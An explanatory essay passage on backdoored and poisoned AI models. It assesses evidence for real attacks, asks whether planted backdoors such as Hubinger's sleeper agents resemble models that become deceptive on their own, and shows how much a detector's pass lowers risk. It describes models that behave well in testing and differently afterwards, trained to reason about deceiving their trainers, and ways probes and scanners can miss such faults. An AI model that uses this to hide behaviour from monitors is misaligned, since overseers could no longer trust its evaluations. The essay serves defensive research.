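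Researchers' demonstrations are sometimes recorded as attacks. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* argues that backdoored models have "already happened in the wild", citing PoisonGPT, a publicly uploaded model that inserted lies into its answers. AISLE, which sells security software, itself calls PoisonGPT a demonstration. PromptRiskDB's *Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning Models in Mobile Apps* likewise records that researchers found 54 real Android apps open to a backdoor attack. The researchers did not show that a criminal had carried one out.

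Propagandists who fill the web with false articles so that chatbots will repeat them are also poisoning training data. But they want the false answer to reach as many people as possible, so they have no reason to use a trigger, which would limit who sees it.

None of these cases is a confirmed attack on a deployed model through a trigger that the model had learned. How much that absence proves depends on how likely such an attack is to be discovered. If each attack had a chance $q$ of public discovery, $N$ independent attacks would all stay hidden with probability $(1-q)^N$. Five conspicuous attacks with $q = 50\%$ would all stay hidden only 3% of the time, but a hundred careful ones with $q = 1\%$ would do so 37% of the time. The lack of confirmed attacks is therefore some evidence against widespread criminal use, but very little evidence about whether an intelligence service has carried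 out a few targeted operations.

Investigators are also much better at finding the other kinds of attack. ThreatRoundup notes that Düzgün's scan covered 572,184 chat templates without running any of them, but nobody can read three million sets of weights that way. A victim whose backdoored sign detector misread a stop sign might well blame dirt or bad light.

A simpler explanation for the gap is economic. Editing a template takes no training or poisoned data, and it fooled enough people to be worth doing. If platforms start to check templates as routinely as they check for viruses, attackers will have more reason to target the weights instead.

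### Does a planted fault resemble a natural one?

Hubinger's group built their sleeper agents with two dangers in mind. An attacker might poison a model, or a model might learn on its own during training to behave well during testing and differently afterwards. A planted backdoor is a real instance of poisoning but only an analogy for a model that becomes deceptive by itself.

The case for the analogy is that planted and accidental faults both stay hidden in ordinary tests, because clean examples don't correct a response to something they never contain. The Swedish sign detector's untrained weights arose by chance, and TrojAI's natural trojans are also hidden faults that nobody planted.

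One argument against using planted backdoors as stand-ins is that they may be too easy to spot. Researchers train the model on many examples in which one trigger leads to one response, which may produce a shallow rule. Microsoft's scanner, for example, uses the isolated attention that trigger words get, a pattern that the company's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls a "double triangle". A model that inferred from many small hints that nobody was watching might have no separate block of trigger words, and so might not produce this pattern.

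The same doubt applies to MacDiarmid's probe. MacDiarmid and colleagues cautioned that its clear signal on the sleeper agents might be a product of the backdoor training, and they did not know whether it would appear in a model that had become deceptive naturally. TrojAI's results give this caution some support, since its probes did worse when the planted response didn't have to follow the trigger immediately. If the placement of the response affects how well probes work, they could do even worse on a fault with no planned response.

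*AuditBench* supports the same conclusion, since its auditor's success depended on how the researchers had planted a behaviour. So no single planting method can represent natural faults in general.

Planted faults can also be harder to deal with than natural ones. An attacker can choose an arbitrary trigger that nobody would guess, whereas a natural fault may depend on something testers would think of, such as whether real customers appear to be using the model. Researchers also select for strong backdoors. TrojAI threw out models whose triggers worked too rarely, and Hubinger's most persistent backdoors were in models trained to reason about how to deceive their trainers. A natural fault that nobody had strengthened in this way might be easier to train away.

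To settle the question, researchers would have to test their tools on natural faults. They would first need another way to find those faults, which is the problem that planting was supposed to solve. Their collection would leave out any faults that this other method missed, so a tool could do well on the test and still miss the best-hidden ones.

### What a pass or a failure allows one to infer

When a defence misses a planted backdoor, anyone with the tester's powers could plant a similar one against a user who relied on that defence. This is true even if the trigger was unoriginal and no criminal has ever tried it. But how widely the result applies depends on those powers. If a defence fails against an attacker who controlled all of training, that is weak evidence that it would fail against one who can add only a few dozen photographs. Similarly, "Sleeper Agents" showed that standard safety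 training does not always remove hidden behaviour, but it did not show that models develop such behaviour by themselves.

A pass is harder to interpret because it depends on which backdoors the tester planted. When a detector clears a model, the odds that the model has a backdoor change by the factor

$$\frac{1 - d}{1 - f}$$

With $d = 90\%$ and $f = 5\%$, this factor is about 0.105, so a risk of one in 1,000 falls to about one in 9,500. But if a real attacker designs a backdoor that the detector catches only 30% of the time, the factor is 0.74 and the risk falls only to about one in 1,360. If the detector flags the attacker's model no more often than a clean one, passing the test does not change the risk. A user who has only the published detection rate should expect a lower one against an attacker who has read the paper.
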